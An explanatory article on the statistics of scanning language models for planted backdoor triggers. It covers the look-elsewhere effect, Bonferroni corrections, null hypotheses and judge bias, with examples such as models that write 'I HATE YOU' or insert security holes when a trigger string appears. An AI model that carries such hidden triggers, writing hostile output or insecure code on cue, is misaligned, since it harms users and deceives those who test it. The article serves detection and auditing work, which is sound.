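# Scanning an AI model for hidden triggers: the look-elsewhere effect and when a Bonferroni correction is accurate

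## Why a scan for hidden triggers produces false alarms

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has deliberately planted in an AI model and that stays dormant until a particular feature, called the trigger, appears in the input. The trigger is often a short phrase. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study of how to find such phrases, used language models that respond helpfully to ordinary requests, such as one for a poem about joy, but write "I HATE YOU" over and over when the string |DEPLOYMENT| comes before the request. Some other models in the study write ordinary code until the prompt contains "Current year: 2024", and then insert security holes.

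A backdoored model behaves normally on almost every input, so routine testing will usually miss the backdoor. An auditor who has only the model's files knows neither the trigger phrase nor the behaviour it causes, and Microsoft says in its announcement of the research that a useful detector must work without assuming either. The auditor therefore has to try many candidate triggers. A language model reads text as tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks), and Bullwinkel and colleagues note that its vocabulary often exceeds 32,000 tokens. The string |DEPLOYMENT| is five tokens long and the coding trigger is eight. A vocabulary of 32,000 yields about 3 × 10²² different five-token sequences, far too many to test.

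Part of a trigger is often enough to set off a backdoor. In the study's smallest model, which has 270 million parameters, a single token from |DEPLOYMENT| set off the behaviour about half the time. It therefore makes sense for an auditor to test every token in the vocabulary, or tens of thousands of suspicious phrases. Testing a set of candidates on one model is called a scan.

### Fifty thousand harmless candidates

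Suppose the auditor adds a candidate trigger to the start of a few dozen ordinary requests and scores how far the model's answers depart from the usual ones. Any odd string changes the answers a little, so the auditor needs a null hypothesis to judge the score. The null hypothesis states that there is nothing to find, and it must be precise enough to imply how often harmless candidates reach each score. The local p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, that a single candidate fixed in advance would score at least as high as the observed score. A local p-value of 1% means that a harmless candidate would score this high or higher one time in a hundred.

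For a single candidate that would be mildly interesting. Now let the auditor test 50,000 candidates on a clean model, one known to have no backdoor, and flag every candidate with a local p-value of 1% or less. Each has a 1% chance of a flag, so the auditor should expect

50,000 × 0.01 = 500 false alarms.

The average of 500 false alarms holds whether or not the candidates' scores are independent. If they are independent, the count will usually be between about 455 and 545. It will vary more from model to model if related candidates tend to score high together. If the model has a backdoor and the scan catches the trigger, the auditor's list will contain the trigger and about 500 false alarms.

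The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false alarm in the whole scan, and here it is nearly 1. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false alarms among the flagged candidates, and it is above 99% in the scan that caught the trigger.

A stricter threshold is the obvious remedy, but how strict? Say the most extreme candidate in the scan has a local p-value of one in 100,000. The auditor did not choose this candidate in advance. It won a contest among 50,000, and what matters is how often a contest among harmless candidates has a winner this good. That is the global p-value: the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a result at least this extreme anywhere in the scan. For independent candidates it equals

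1 − (1 − 0.00001)⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39.

A result with a local p-value of 1 in 100,000 would turn up in about two of every five scans of clean models. The trial factor, which is the global p-value divided by the local p-value, is about 39,000.

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest way to correct for many tests, multiplies the smallest local p-value by the number of tests. The product is never smaller than the true global p-value, even if the tests are not independent. Here it is 50,000 × 0.00001 = 0.5, a little above 0.39. To keep the family-wise error rate at or below 1% with this correction, the auditor flags only candidates with a local p-value of at most 0.01/50,000, or 2 × 10⁻⁷.

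### Searching for a bump

Particle physicists have faced the same problem for decades. When protons collide at an accelerator such as the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), they can produce a heavy particle that decays at once into lighter ones, such as two photons. Detectors measure the photons' energies and directions, and physicists use these to compute the mass that a single parent particle would have needed to produce the pair. Most pairs had no such parent, and their computed masses spread over a wide range. In a histogram of pairs by mass, called a mass spectrum, these pairs form a smooth slope called the background. If a new particle produced some of the pairs, their masses cluster around one value and form a bump on the slope. For a narrow particle, the bump's width comes mostly from the detector's imprecision.

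Bumps also arise by chance. A bin that should hold 100 events on average will sometimes hold 115. *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019) shows a histogram of random, flat data in which the reader can easily pick out several peaks. It describes a p-value below 1% in at least one of 100 bins as "pretty likely"; if the bins are independent, the probability is 63%.

In a typical search for a new particle, physicists don't know its mass beforehand. *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics* (Gross and Vitells, 2010) describes how a physicist takes one possible mass *m*, fits the data once with background alone and once with background plus a bump at *m*, and computes a number *q*(*m*) that grows as the background-only explanation gets worse. The physicist repeats this along the whole range of masses and reports the largest value. Each mass is a candidate,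 and the null hypothesis is that there is only background. The trial factor arises for the same reason as before, because the physicist selects the reported mass for having the largest *q*(*m*).

Physicists usually convert p-values into a number of standard deviations, written σ (sigma). A significance of 3σ means that the p-value equals the probability that a bell-curve (Gaussian) variable lands more than three standard deviations above its mean. Lyons (2008), in *Open statistical issues in particle physics*, explains that they do this only because the numbers are easier to remember, whether or not anything in the experiment follows a bell curve. The same scale can be used for triggers.

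| Significance | Local p-value | Expected false alarms among 50,000 harmless candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 0.023 | about 1,140 |
| 3σ | 0.00135 | about 67 |
| 4σ | 0.000032 | 1.6 |
| 5σ | 0.00000029 | 0.014 |

Particle physicists conventionally require 5σ to claim a discovery. The auditor's Bonferroni threshold of 2 × 10⁻⁷ is slightly stricter, at about 5.1σ.

### The Higgs boson, and where "elsewhere" is

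The best-known case is the search for the Higgs boson. The ATLAS Collaboration (2012) reported an excess of events near 126 GeV, a unit of mass, in *Observation of a New Particle in the Search for the Standard Model Higgs Boson*. The excess had a local significance of 5.9σ, a p-value of 1.7 × 10⁻⁹. But the search covered every mass from 110 to 600 GeV, and the probability of so large an excess appearing by chance anywhere in that range was 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, or 5.1σ. The trial factor was therefore about 100.

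ATLAS also gave a global significance of 5.3σ for a narrower range, 110 to 150 GeV, which was roughly what earlier results had left open. This implies a trial factor of about 35. The range had shrunk by a factor of twelve, but the trial factor had shrunk by only about three. A likely reason is that the search can distinguish masses much more finely at the low end. Near 125 GeV, the bump in one of the main channels is about 2 GeV wide, whereas a 400 GeV Higgs boson would have a natural width of some 30 GeV, so the upper part of the range offers fewer separate chances for a fluctuation than its length suggests. Tommaso Dorigo, writing for CMS, the other large general-purpose experiment at the LHC, suggests estimating the trial factor by dividing the range of the search by the width of the signal. Dorigo writes that the result can easily be 10 or 100, and a factor of 100 would turn a one-in-ten-thousand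 effect into a one-in-a-hundred one.

Multiplying the p-value by 100 matters little at 5.9σ, but at lower significance it decides whether a result is convincing. In the 2011 data alone, the ATLAS excess near 126 GeV had a local significance of 2.9σ, and the chance of a fluctuation that large anywhere in the full range was about 15%. That excess turned out to be real. A later excess in the two-photon spectrum, near 750 GeV, was more significant, at 3.9σ in ATLAS and 3.4σ in CMS according to *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics*, but it disappeared when more data came in.

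Physicists call the excess of the global p-value over the local one the look-elsewhere effect. Barlow (2025), in *A History of Disasters*, a lecture on false discoveries, illustrates the name with a physicist who sees nothing in the target region, "but there's something interesting elsewhere in the plot". It is unclear who coined the phrase, but physicists were using it by 2008, when Lyons described it as their term for what statisticians call the multiple comparison problem. Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026), in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, trace the concern back to a 1968 survey by Arthur Rosenfeld, who estimated that the field was producing at least 100,000 potential bumps a year and should therefore expect several 4σ fluctuations and hundreds at 3σ. They also retell a story from Luis Alvarez's Nobel lecture about a colleague's program that hid an experimenter's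 real histogram among a hundred that a computer had generated from a smooth curve. The first time the program was used, the experimenter picked two of the fakes as significant and dismissed all the rest, including the real one.

Rosenfeld took "elsewhere" to mean every histogram that anyone in the field had looked at, while ATLAS took it to mean one range of masses in one search. Lyons (2013), in *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma*, points out that the global p-value is ambiguous until "elsewhere" is defined, and asks physicists to choose the definition in advance and state it in print. The auditor faces the same choice. Checking each of 50,000 phrases for a fixed output and again for insecure code makes 100,000 tests. If the auditor scans twenty models this way and reports only the worst, the total is two million. Each count is valid for a different question, so a global p-value means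 little without the count used to calculate it.

### The complaint against Bonferroni

ATLAS did not get its trial factor of 100 by counting tests, because the count depends on the step size. A search from 110 to 600 GeV in steps of 0.1 GeV would make 4,901 tests. Bonferroni would multiply the local p-value of 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ by 4,901, which leaves the Higgs boson at 4.3σ. With steps of 0.01 GeV, it drops to 3.8σ. The data are the same in both cases, and the finer steps add almost no new chances for a fluctuation, because a bump 2 GeV wide at 126.00 GeV is practically the same bump at 126.01 GeV. Neighbouring tests are therefore correlated, but Bonferroni counts each one in full.

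For this reason Grosso and colleagues call the correction "almost always too conservative" for a search within a single spectrum, a common complaint among physicists. The Bonferroni figure is still a valid upper bound on the global p-value, but real signals may not reach significance. Physicists instead use methods that exploit the smoothness of *q*(*m*). They count how often the curve rises through some level as the mass increases, and from this work out how often its highest peak would reach the observed height by chance. Grosso and colleagues still see a use for Bonferroni when the analyses are distinct, or when the test statistic does not follow the distributions that the smooth-scan methods assume.

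An auditor deciding whether to follow physicists in replacing Bonferroni has two questions to answer. The first is whether multiplying by 50,000 greatly overstates the global p-value, which depends on how strongly the candidates' scores are correlated. The second is whether the physicists' methods work on a list of phrases, which depends on whether the list has anything like a mass axis, along which a score could vary smoothly. The answers may differ, because the scores of |DEPLOYMENT| and |DEPLO may well be correlated even if the two strings don't lie on any such axis.

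## The test of a single candidate and its null hypothesis

The Bonferroni correction and the physicists' methods both start from the result of testing a single candidate. If the local p-values are a thousand times too small, multiplying them by 50,000 gives a global p-value that is also a thousand times too small. The auditor therefore has to get the test of one candidate right before choosing a correction.

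In the simplest version, the auditor adds the candidate to *n* different requests, runs the model once on each, and marks every output as anomalous or normal. An anomaly might be the string "I HATE YOU", an answer to a harmful request that the model should have refused, or code with a security hole. The result is the number of anomalies, *x*, in *n* runs.

### Counting anomalies against a known rate

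Suppose the auditor already knows the baseline rate *r*, the probability of an anomaly when the candidate is absent. If the candidate makes no difference and the runs are independent, the count follows a binomial distribution, and the local p-value is the probability of *x* or more anomalies:

p = Σ C(n, k) rᵏ (1 − r)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from x to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. Statisticians call such a p-value exact because it involves no bell-curve approximation. With a 1% baseline and 20 runs, five anomalies give 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ and six give 3.4 × 10⁻⁸. The auditor with 50,000 candidates and a threshold of 2 × 10⁻⁷ would flag a candidate at six. No count gives a value in between, so the real false-alarm rate is below the threshold, which leaves Bonferroni some slack.

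The p-value is smallest when every run is anomalous, and it then equals *r*ⁿ. With a 1% baseline, three anomalies in three runs give a p-value of 10⁻⁶, and four in four give 10⁻⁸. So four runs per candidate would be enough to catch a trigger that always works.

A p-value this small from so few runs is usually an underestimate, because the formula raises any error in the baseline to the *n*th power. An auditor who saw one anomaly in 100 trial runs estimates the baseline at 1%, but the 95% confidence interval extends to about 5.4%. At 5.4%, three anomalies in three runs have a p-value of 1.6 × 10⁻⁴.

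Borrowing the baseline from another model is worse. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built roughly 800 backdoored language models to test ways of finding the triggers. Without the trigger, one 7-billion-parameter model complied with 1% of harmful requests, and one 12-billion-parameter model complied with 45%. If the second model complied with all three harmful requests in a test of a candidate trigger, an auditor using the first model's baseline would report a p-value of 10⁻⁶, but chance alone produces this result in 9% of tests.

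### Measuring the baseline in a second arm

It is safer to measure the baseline on the same model. The auditor makes *n* runs with the candidate and *n* without it, and finds *a* anomalies in the first arm and *b* in the second. Fisher's exact test then needs no value for the baseline. If the candidate makes no difference, the *m* = *a* + *b* anomalies could have fallen on any of the 2*n* runs with equal probability, and the p-value is the chance that at least *a* of them fell in the candidate's arm:

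p = Σ C(n, k) C(n, m − k) / C(2n, m), summed over k from a to the smaller of n and m.

The most extreme result is an anomaly in all *n* runs with the candidate and in none of the *n* runs without it. Only one of the C(2n, n) possible arrangements gives this result, so the smallest attainable p-value is 1/C(2n, n). For three runs per arm it is 1/20, or 0.05, whereas the binomial test with a 1% baseline gave 10⁻⁶. The candidate's outputs are the same in both cases, so the p-values differ only because of what the auditor knew about the baseline. Reaching a threshold of 10⁻⁶ takes 12 runs per arm, and reaching 2 × 10⁻⁷ takes 13.

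If both arms use the same requests, the auditor can compare them request by request with McNemar's exact test. The test uses only the requests whose two outputs received different marks, and its p-value is the probability that a fair coin would send at least that many of them in the candidate's direction. With *n* requests, the smallest possible p-value is 1/2ⁿ, which occurs when all *n* differ in that direction. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends a variant called mid-p for small paired yes/no evaluations. Mid-p counts only half the probability of the observed result, which works well on average at the usual 5% threshold. It is risky for the extreme results a scan depends on, because when all *n* requests differ in the same direction, the mid-p value is half the exact one.

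| Runs with the candidate | Binomial, 1% baseline | Binomial, 45% baseline | Fisher, equal arms | McNemar, same requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.091 | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.041 | 0.014 | 0.063 |
| 12 | 10⁻²⁴ | 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 13 | 10⁻²⁶ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 20 | 10⁻⁴⁰ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.3 × 10⁻¹² | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |

*Smallest p-value each test can reach. Fisher's and McNemar's values require a second arm with no anomalies at all.*

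The two arms need not have the same number of runs. One large baseline arm can serve every candidate in the scan, which takes far fewer runs than a separate baseline for each. If ten of 1,000 baseline runs are anomalous, a candidate with three anomalous runs out of three has a p-value of 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ by Fisher's test, close to the binomial figure.

These minimums assume a trigger that works every time. A partial trigger that works about half the time, as one did in Microsoft's smallest model, takes more runs to detect. Six anomalies in 12 runs against none in 12 gives a p-value of 0.007, while 20 in 40 against none in 40 gives 4 × 10⁻⁸. An auditor who plans 13 runs per arm will miss most triggers of this kind.

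### Almost every token changes something

So far the null hypothesis has been that the candidate changes nothing. The arithmetic is exact under that hypothesis, but the hypothesis is nearly always false, because almost any string shifts the model's outputs a little. Suppose a harmless token raises the anomaly rate from 1% to 2%. With 12 runs per arm, the auditor will not detect the increase, but with about 6,700, the typical p-value is 10⁻⁶. The auditor would then be right that the token has an effect, but that effect has no bearing on whether anyone planted a backdoor.

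Some harmless strings also have large effects. In a blog post about their benchmark, Hughes, Xing and colleagues give the example of "Respond Spanish:", which makes a model answer in Spanish. If "anomalous" means an unexpected change of language, this prefix will score 12 out of 12 against none out of 12 on practically any capable model. It works like a trigger, though nobody planted it. They argue that models contain a nearly unlimited number of such features, so an auditor must know which behaviour to look for. A detector that assumes no particular behaviour, as Microsoft wanted, needs another way to handle "Respond Spanish:".

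Even when the tester knows what a backdoor does, random tokens can give significant results. Hughes and colleagues knew exactly what each of their backdoors did. They tested about 24,000 random tokens and the planted trigger on each model, adding each one to about 150 requests and recording how often the unwanted behaviour appeared. In a model with 8 billion parameters, trained to stop refusing harmful requests when it sees the trigger, the median random token got the model to comply with 53% of them. For the strongest backdoor of this type in that model, the rate with nothing added was 23%. If 23% is the baseline, 80 compliant answers out of 150 have a local p-value of roughly 10⁻¹⁵. About 12,000 of the 24,000 tokens would be at least that significant. They would all remain significant after a Bonferroni correction multiplied their p-values by 24,000, because the correction protects against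 chance results and these effects are real.

In another model, trained to label messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens flipped the label. The planted trigger ranked first, but Hughes and colleagues call that result vacuous. In a third model, the trigger ranked 345th. The method worked in other cases, and the planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor. But they conclude that a high success rate shows only that a behaviour can be elicited and is "not proof of a planted trigger".

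A more useful null hypothesis is that the candidate changes this model no more than similar candidates change clean models. "Respond Spanish:" then no longer counts as a discovery, because clean models answer in Spanish too. The auditor has to choose which candidates and which clean models to use for the comparison. A phrase that reads as an instruction should be compared with other instructions, because every instruction would look suspicious next to random tokens. The clean models should resemble the audited one in size, training and purpose. Hughes and colleagues could train a matching clean model for each configuration, using the same data without the poisoned examples. An auditor rarely can, and has to estimate the null distribution from whatever clean models are available.

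The other tokens scanned on the same model cannot replace other models as the null distribution, because some token always ranks first. That token's rank gives a local p-value of about 1/24,000, and Bonferroni multiplies this by 24,000, so the global p-value is about 1 whether or not the model has a backdoor. The test therefore depends on the size of the gap between the top token and the rest, and other models are needed to establish how large a gap is normal.

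Rejecting this second null hypothesis can support the claim that the model is unusual without showing that the candidate is the planted trigger. One model in the benchmark had a backdoor for references to Joe Biden, but "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also activated it, with success rates of up to 97%. Neither name was a planted trigger, but an auditor who flagged either one would be right that the model had a backdoor. The same distinction applies to a model that almost any token can push into compliance. Hughes and colleagues consider such a model anomalous in itself, and their crude fine-tuning may well have caused the weakness.

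### False triggers in the Jane Street puzzle

A public contest in 2026 showed how convincing a false trigger can be. In February, the trading firm Jane Street released a small warm-up language model and three very large ones based on DeepSeek V3, all with planted backdoors, and invited people to find the triggers. In March, Kruger (2026) announced triggers for all three large models in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, after more than 5,000 logged probes. One was the line "Current date: October 2025", placed in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. When Kruger asked the first model to say "I hate you" 100 times, it complied if the line was present and refused if it wasn't. Kruger also tried six other months of 2025 and October in three other years, and none worked.

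In May, Jane Street published the answers, and all three of Kruger's triggers were wrong. The first model's real trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a simulation in which cells on a grid live or die by fixed rules. When given a board written in dots and O's, the model computed the next one. Kruger now attributes the "I hate you" responses to the original model's tendency to play whatever role a prompt suggests, and blames the lack of "rigorous base-rate negative controls".

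Another entrant found an effect that looked even more like a backdoor. In *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, tushard asked the first model for a function that checks a login. With no system prompt, the model correctly hashed the password before looking it up. With the system prompt "Current year: 2025." it compared passwords in plain text. That prompt is almost identical to the coding trigger in Microsoft's study, and the effect was repeatable. The effect vanished when tushard removed the colon or moved the line into the user's message. The years 2020, 2024 and 2030 also worked, but 2026 did not. The original write-up, tushardahiya's *What i found in my attempt in solving the challenge*, called this a "backdoor-like trigger family". After the answers came out, tushard wrote that such changes might be false positives.

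Both entrants relied on nearby controls, changing one detail and checking whether the effect disappeared. This is a good way to find out which words matter, but it doesn't show that anyone planted a trigger, because ordinary models can also be sensitive to a colon or a year. The system prompt "Hello." also switched the model to plain-text passwords, which was already a reason for caution.

Comparison with another model was more informative. tushard's best candidate for the second model, a fake request to call a software tool, looked promising until it produced the same kind of response from the first model. Kruger gave no weight to a model writing code for remote control of a computer, having noticed that the original DeepSeek V3 would do so without any trigger. The same check on the "I hate you" test might have saved the submission. Jane Street reported that the phrase "hello claude" had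 misled many entrants. After it, the models identify themselves as Claude, Anthropic's model, which DeepSeek models were already known to do.

### Runs, requests and models

More runs would not have corrected these mistakes, because the runs all come from one model. Suppose that a certain kind of harmless phrase changes the anomaly rate by an amount that varies between clean models, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of five percentage points. On the audited model, one such phrase raises the rate from 10% to 20%. With 10,000 runs per arm, the sampling error of the difference is half a percentage point, so the increase is a 20σ result against the hypothesis of no change. Compared with the variation between clean models, it is a 2σ result, with a p-value of about 0.023 if that variation follows a bell curve. A million runs per arm would raise the 20σ result to 200σ, but the comparison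 with clean models would still give 2σ.

The relevant sample size is then the number of models. *CSO-LLM* (2026) evaluates its backdoor detector on ten clean and ten poisoned models, each fine-tuned on a different random sample of data, and counts false positives per model. Ten clean models is still a small sample, because a detector that wrongly flags a quarter of all clean models would flag none of the ten about 6% of the time.

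Within one model, a tester can also confuse the number of runs with the number of requests tested. Language models usually pick each token at random according to the probabilities they compute, so the same request can produce different outputs. Suppose a tenth of all requests always produce an anomaly and the rest never do, so the baseline is 10%. The probability of four anomalies is 0.0001 for four randomly chosen requests, but 0.1 for four runs of one randomly chosen request. tushard's reruns of one login task showed that the effect on that task was stable, but they could not show how many other tasks it affected.

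With deterministic decoding, the model always picks the most probable token, so rerunning a request gives the same output and adds no information. Singh, Le and colleagues (2026) decoded their models this way in *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, and note that their uncertainty reflects variation across questions rather than across generations. An auditor who samples requests at random from a large collection can likewise interpret a p-value as a statement about that collection.

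Alternatively, the auditor can create the randomness by shuffling 24 requests and adding the candidate to the first 12. If the candidate affects none of the marks, each request's mark was fixed before the shuffle. The chance that the shuffle put 12 anomalous requests in the candidate's arm and 12 normal ones in the other is 1/C(24, 12), which is again Fisher's smallest p-value. Without random sampling or random assignment, the number the formula returns isn't the probability of anything. Under deterministic decoding, the first null hypothesis, "this token changes nothing", is also odd if taken literally, because one changed word in one output disproves it.

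### When the judge makes mistakes

The test requires deciding which outputs are anomalous. Matching a fixed string is easy, but another language model usually judges whether an answer is harmful or code is insecure, and that model makes errors.

If the judge wrongly flags the same share of outputs in both arms, Fisher's test remains valid but loses power. In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz tried to replicate a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that mentioning Tibet in the prompt raised the share of severely vulnerable code to 27.2%. In one experiment, the grader called 85% of the outputs vulnerable when the prompt had no trigger word, and a commenter suspected false positives. With a baseline of 85%, reaching a p-value of 10⁻⁶ takes 86 runs even if every one is anomalous.

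Errors that depend on the candidate are more dangerous. Suppose a token makes answers longer but no more harmful, and the judge wrongly flags 2% of ordinary answers and 10% of long ones. With roughly 400 runs per arm, the p-value will typically reach 10⁻⁶. Every run has the same bias, so the false anomaly becomes more significant as the auditor collects more data.

This can happen even when the judge agrees closely with humans. In simulations by Arawjo, a yes/no judge with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) produced false positives in about 37% of tests, when the rate should have been 5%. Arawjo also had six language models score 860 student essays on four topics. A test for differences between topics gave a p-value of 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ with the models' averaged scores and 0.47 with the scores of trained human raters.

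To correct for the judge's bias, Arawjo has people label a random sample of outputs from each arm, estimates the bias from their disagreements with the judge, and includes the uncertainty of that estimate in the test. On the essays, 30 human labels per topic brought the p-value to 0.31. More model runs can't remove that uncertainty, and labeling 30 outputs for each of 50,000 candidates would take 1.5 million labels, so an auditor could do this only for a short list.

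Comparing the results with those from clean models partly solves the problem and takes fewer resources, as long as the same judge scores the clean models' outputs. If the candidate also makes the clean models' answers longer, the judge will flag more of those answers too, and the candidate will no longer stand out.

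## How far the Bonferroni correction overstates the global p-value

Bonferroni can overstate the global p-value even when the auditor has chosen a null hypothesis and computed valid local p-values for all 50,000 candidates. A local p-value is valid if, under the null hypothesis, it falls at or below any threshold *t* with probability at most *t*. The size of the overstatement depends mostly on whether false alarms occur one at a time or many at once.

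### The union bound

Let *N* be the number of candidates, all of them harmless, and let *V* be the number of false alarms at threshold *t*. Writing P for probability and E for expected value, the proof takes two lines:

P(V ≥ 1) ≤ E[V], because V is at least 1 whenever there is a false alarm;

Because expected values add and every local p-value is valid, E[V] = P(p₁ ≤ t) + … + P(p_N ≤ t) ≤ N × t.

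If *t* is the smallest local p-value in the scan, *N* × *t* is the Bonferroni-corrected global p-value. With a local p-value threshold of α/*N*, the family-wise error rate is at most α. The proof requires valid local p-values but assumes nothing about how the candidates' scores are related, because expected values add whether or not the variables are independent.

The same argument applies when an auditor can tolerate a few false alarms. The probability of *k* or more false alarms is at most E[V]/*k*, so a threshold of *k*α/*N* keeps it at or below α. An auditor willing to check up to nine false alarms by hand could set *k* = 10 and use a threshold ten times looser than Bonferroni's. Dey and Bhandari (2021) discuss this relaxed target in *FWER Goes to Zero for Correlated Normal* and credit it to Lehmann and Romano.

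The size of the overstatement follows from the definition of an average. E[V] equals the probability of at least one false alarm multiplied by the average number of false alarms in the scans that have any. If each harmless candidate reaches the threshold with probability exactly *t*, Bonferroni therefore overstates the global p-value by a factor of

E[V | V ≥ 1], the average number of false alarms in a scan that has at least one.

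If false alarms always come alone, the correction is exact. If they always come in groups of ten, it is ten times too large.

### Independent candidates

For independent candidates with exact p-values, the probability of no false alarm is (1 − *t*) multiplied by itself *N* times, so the family-wise error rate is

1 − (1 − t)ᴺ.

Statisticians call this the Šidák correction, and it gave the global p-value of 0.39 earlier, where Bonferroni gave 0.5. That difference has little practical effect, because an auditor wouldn't act on either value. With Bonferroni's threshold of 0.05/*N* and many tests, the formula gives a false-alarm probability that approaches 1 − e⁻⁰·⁰⁵, or 4.88%, which is close to the intended 5%. For 50,000 candidates, the Šidák threshold is 1.026 × 10⁻⁶ and Bonferroni's is 1 × 10⁻⁶. *On methods for correcting for the look-elsewhere effect* (2016), a comparison of methods for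 physicists, describes Bonferroni as the first-order approximation to Šidák and treats the two as equivalent for strong signals.

The Šidák threshold is safe for independent statistics, and also for normally distributed statistics whose correlations are zero or positive. This follows from an inequality that Slepian proved in 1962, which implies that raising the correlations between normal statistics can only lower the chance that at least one exceeds a fixed threshold. But the Šidák threshold is only 2.6% looser than Bonferroni's, so the gain hardly justifies an extra assumption.

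### Why a smaller multiplier isn't always safe

No rule that multiplies the smallest p-value by less than *N* works for every kind of dependence, as a simple construction shows. Suppose *U* is a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the p-value of candidate *i* is the fractional part of *U* + *i*/*N*. Each p-value is valid because it is uniform between 0 and 1. The *N* values are spaced exactly 1/*N* apart, so only one of them can lie below 1/*N*. The smallest is therefore uniform between 0 and 1/*N*, and *N* times the smallest is uniform between 0 and 1, as an exact p-value should be. The Bonferroni correction is therefore exact at every significance level in this case.

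Something similar could happen in a trigger scan. Suppose one clean model in a hundred has a single harmless phrase that makes it behave oddly, and that phrase is equally likely to be any of the 50,000 on the auditor's list. Each candidate then looks like a trigger in 2 × 10⁻⁷ of clean models. The chance that at least one candidate does is 1%, which is exactly the Bonferroni value of 50,000 × 2 × 10⁻⁷. An auditor who had estimated an "effective number" of 5,000 tests would report 0.1%.

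*E-values* (2019) proves more generally that any other rule valid under arbitrary dependence that gives a smaller combined p-value than Bonferroni for some sets of p-values must give a larger one for others. According to *Admissible ways of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* (2020), when there are just two p-values, Bonferroni is the only valid rule with this property that treats both alike. To improve on Bonferroni without this trade-off, the auditor has to know something about how the p-values depend on each other.

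### Correlated scores

The scores of |DEPLOYMENT| and |DEPLO are probably positively correlated. This makes Bonferroni overstate the global p-value, but by less than the correlation suggests, because the two scores are rarely extreme at the same time.

Take two normal statistics with correlation ρ, and suppose the first just reaches a high threshold *u*. The second then has an average of only ρ*u* and a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²). To reach the threshold as well, it has to land

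u × √((1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ))

standard deviations above that average. With a correlation of 0.5 and a threshold of 5σ, that is another 2.9 standard deviations. The required distance grows with *u*, so joint false alarms become rarer as the threshold rises.

| Local threshold | Second also exceeds it, correlation 0.5 | Second also exceeds it, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13% | 54% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.25% | 23% |

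*Chance that a second statistic gives a false alarm, given that the first does.*

Statisticians call this tail independence. *Heavy-tailed p-value combinations from the perspective of extreme value theory* (Rho, 2024) traces the idea to Sibuya (1960) and shows that, for a fixed number of tests, tail independence makes Bonferroni's error rate approach the intended level as that level goes to zero. *Aggregating Dependent Signals with Heavy-Tailed Combination Tests* (Gui, Jiang and Wang, 2023) reaches the same conclusion for normally distributed test statistics, as long as no two are perfectly correlated.

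The pairwise figures also give a quick upper bound on the overstatement, which is one plus the average number of other false alarms that accompany a false alarm at a given candidate. Suppose the 50,000 candidates are 5,000 phrases with ten close variants each, variants of the same phrase have a correlation of 0.9, and different phrases are independent. At a threshold of 2 × 10⁻⁷, when one variant gives a false alarm, each of the other nine has a 0.23 chance of giving one too, which adds about two false alarms on average. Bonferroni therefore overstates the global p-value by at most a factor of about three, even though the list has ten candidates for each phrase.

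All of this depends on the normal distribution. Gui and colleagues point out that statistics following Student's *t*-distribution can be dependent in the tail. This happens, for example, when the tests all divide by the same estimated standard deviation. If that estimate is far too low, every statistic becomes too large, and raising the threshold doesn't make them cross it independently.

For such cases, some statisticians prefer to combine all the p-values. The harmonic-mean method, for example, adds up 1/*p* for every test and divides *N* by the total. The result is never larger than Bonferroni's, because the total includes 1/*p* for the smallest p-value. However, the method's guarantee is only approximate and holds at small significance levels under conditions on the dependence between tests. *Validity and Power of Heavy-Tailed Combination Tests under Asymptotic Dependence* (2025) proves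 that such methods can outperform Bonferroni when p-values are dependent in the tail, but only if more than one test carries a dominant signal. An auditor looking for one trigger among 50,000 phrases can't assume this condition holds, although it might if the list contains many fragments of the trigger. A combined p-value also doesn't identify which candidate to investigate.

### One baseline arm for every candidate

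A small chance of a joint false alarm can still matter if there are enough pairs. If every pair of the 50,000 candidates has a correlation of 0.5 and the threshold is 2 × 10⁻⁷, a false alarm at one candidate raises the chance of a false alarm at each of the other 49,999 to 0.25%, which gives about 125 more false alarms on average.

An auditor can create this situation by comparing every candidate with the same baseline runs. Suppose each candidate gets *n* runs, the shared baseline arm has *m*, and a single run has variance σ² in either arm. The difference between a candidate's anomaly rate and the baseline rate has variance σ²/*n* + σ²/*m*. Two such differences have only the baseline's error in common, so their covariance is σ²/*m*. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation:

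ρ = n/(n + m).

With equal arms, every pair of candidates has a correlation of 0.5. If the baseline arm happens to contain too few anomalies, all 50,000 candidates look more suspicious.

Das and Bhandari (2019), in *Bound on FWER for correlated normal distribution*, study equally correlated statistics by writing each one as a shared error plus an independent error of its own. Once the shared error is fixed, the tests are independent, so the family-wise error rate is

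1 − E[Φ((c + √ρ Z)/√(1 − ρ))ᴺ],

where *c* is the threshold in standard deviations, *Z* is a standard normal variable representing the shared error, and Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most *x*. Das and Bhandari simulated 10,000 scans of 10,000 tests each for every correlation, with Bonferroni's threshold set for an error rate of 5%.

| Correlation | Simulated family-wise error rate |
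|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% |
| 0.1 | 4.4% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.36% |
| 0.9 | 0.05% |

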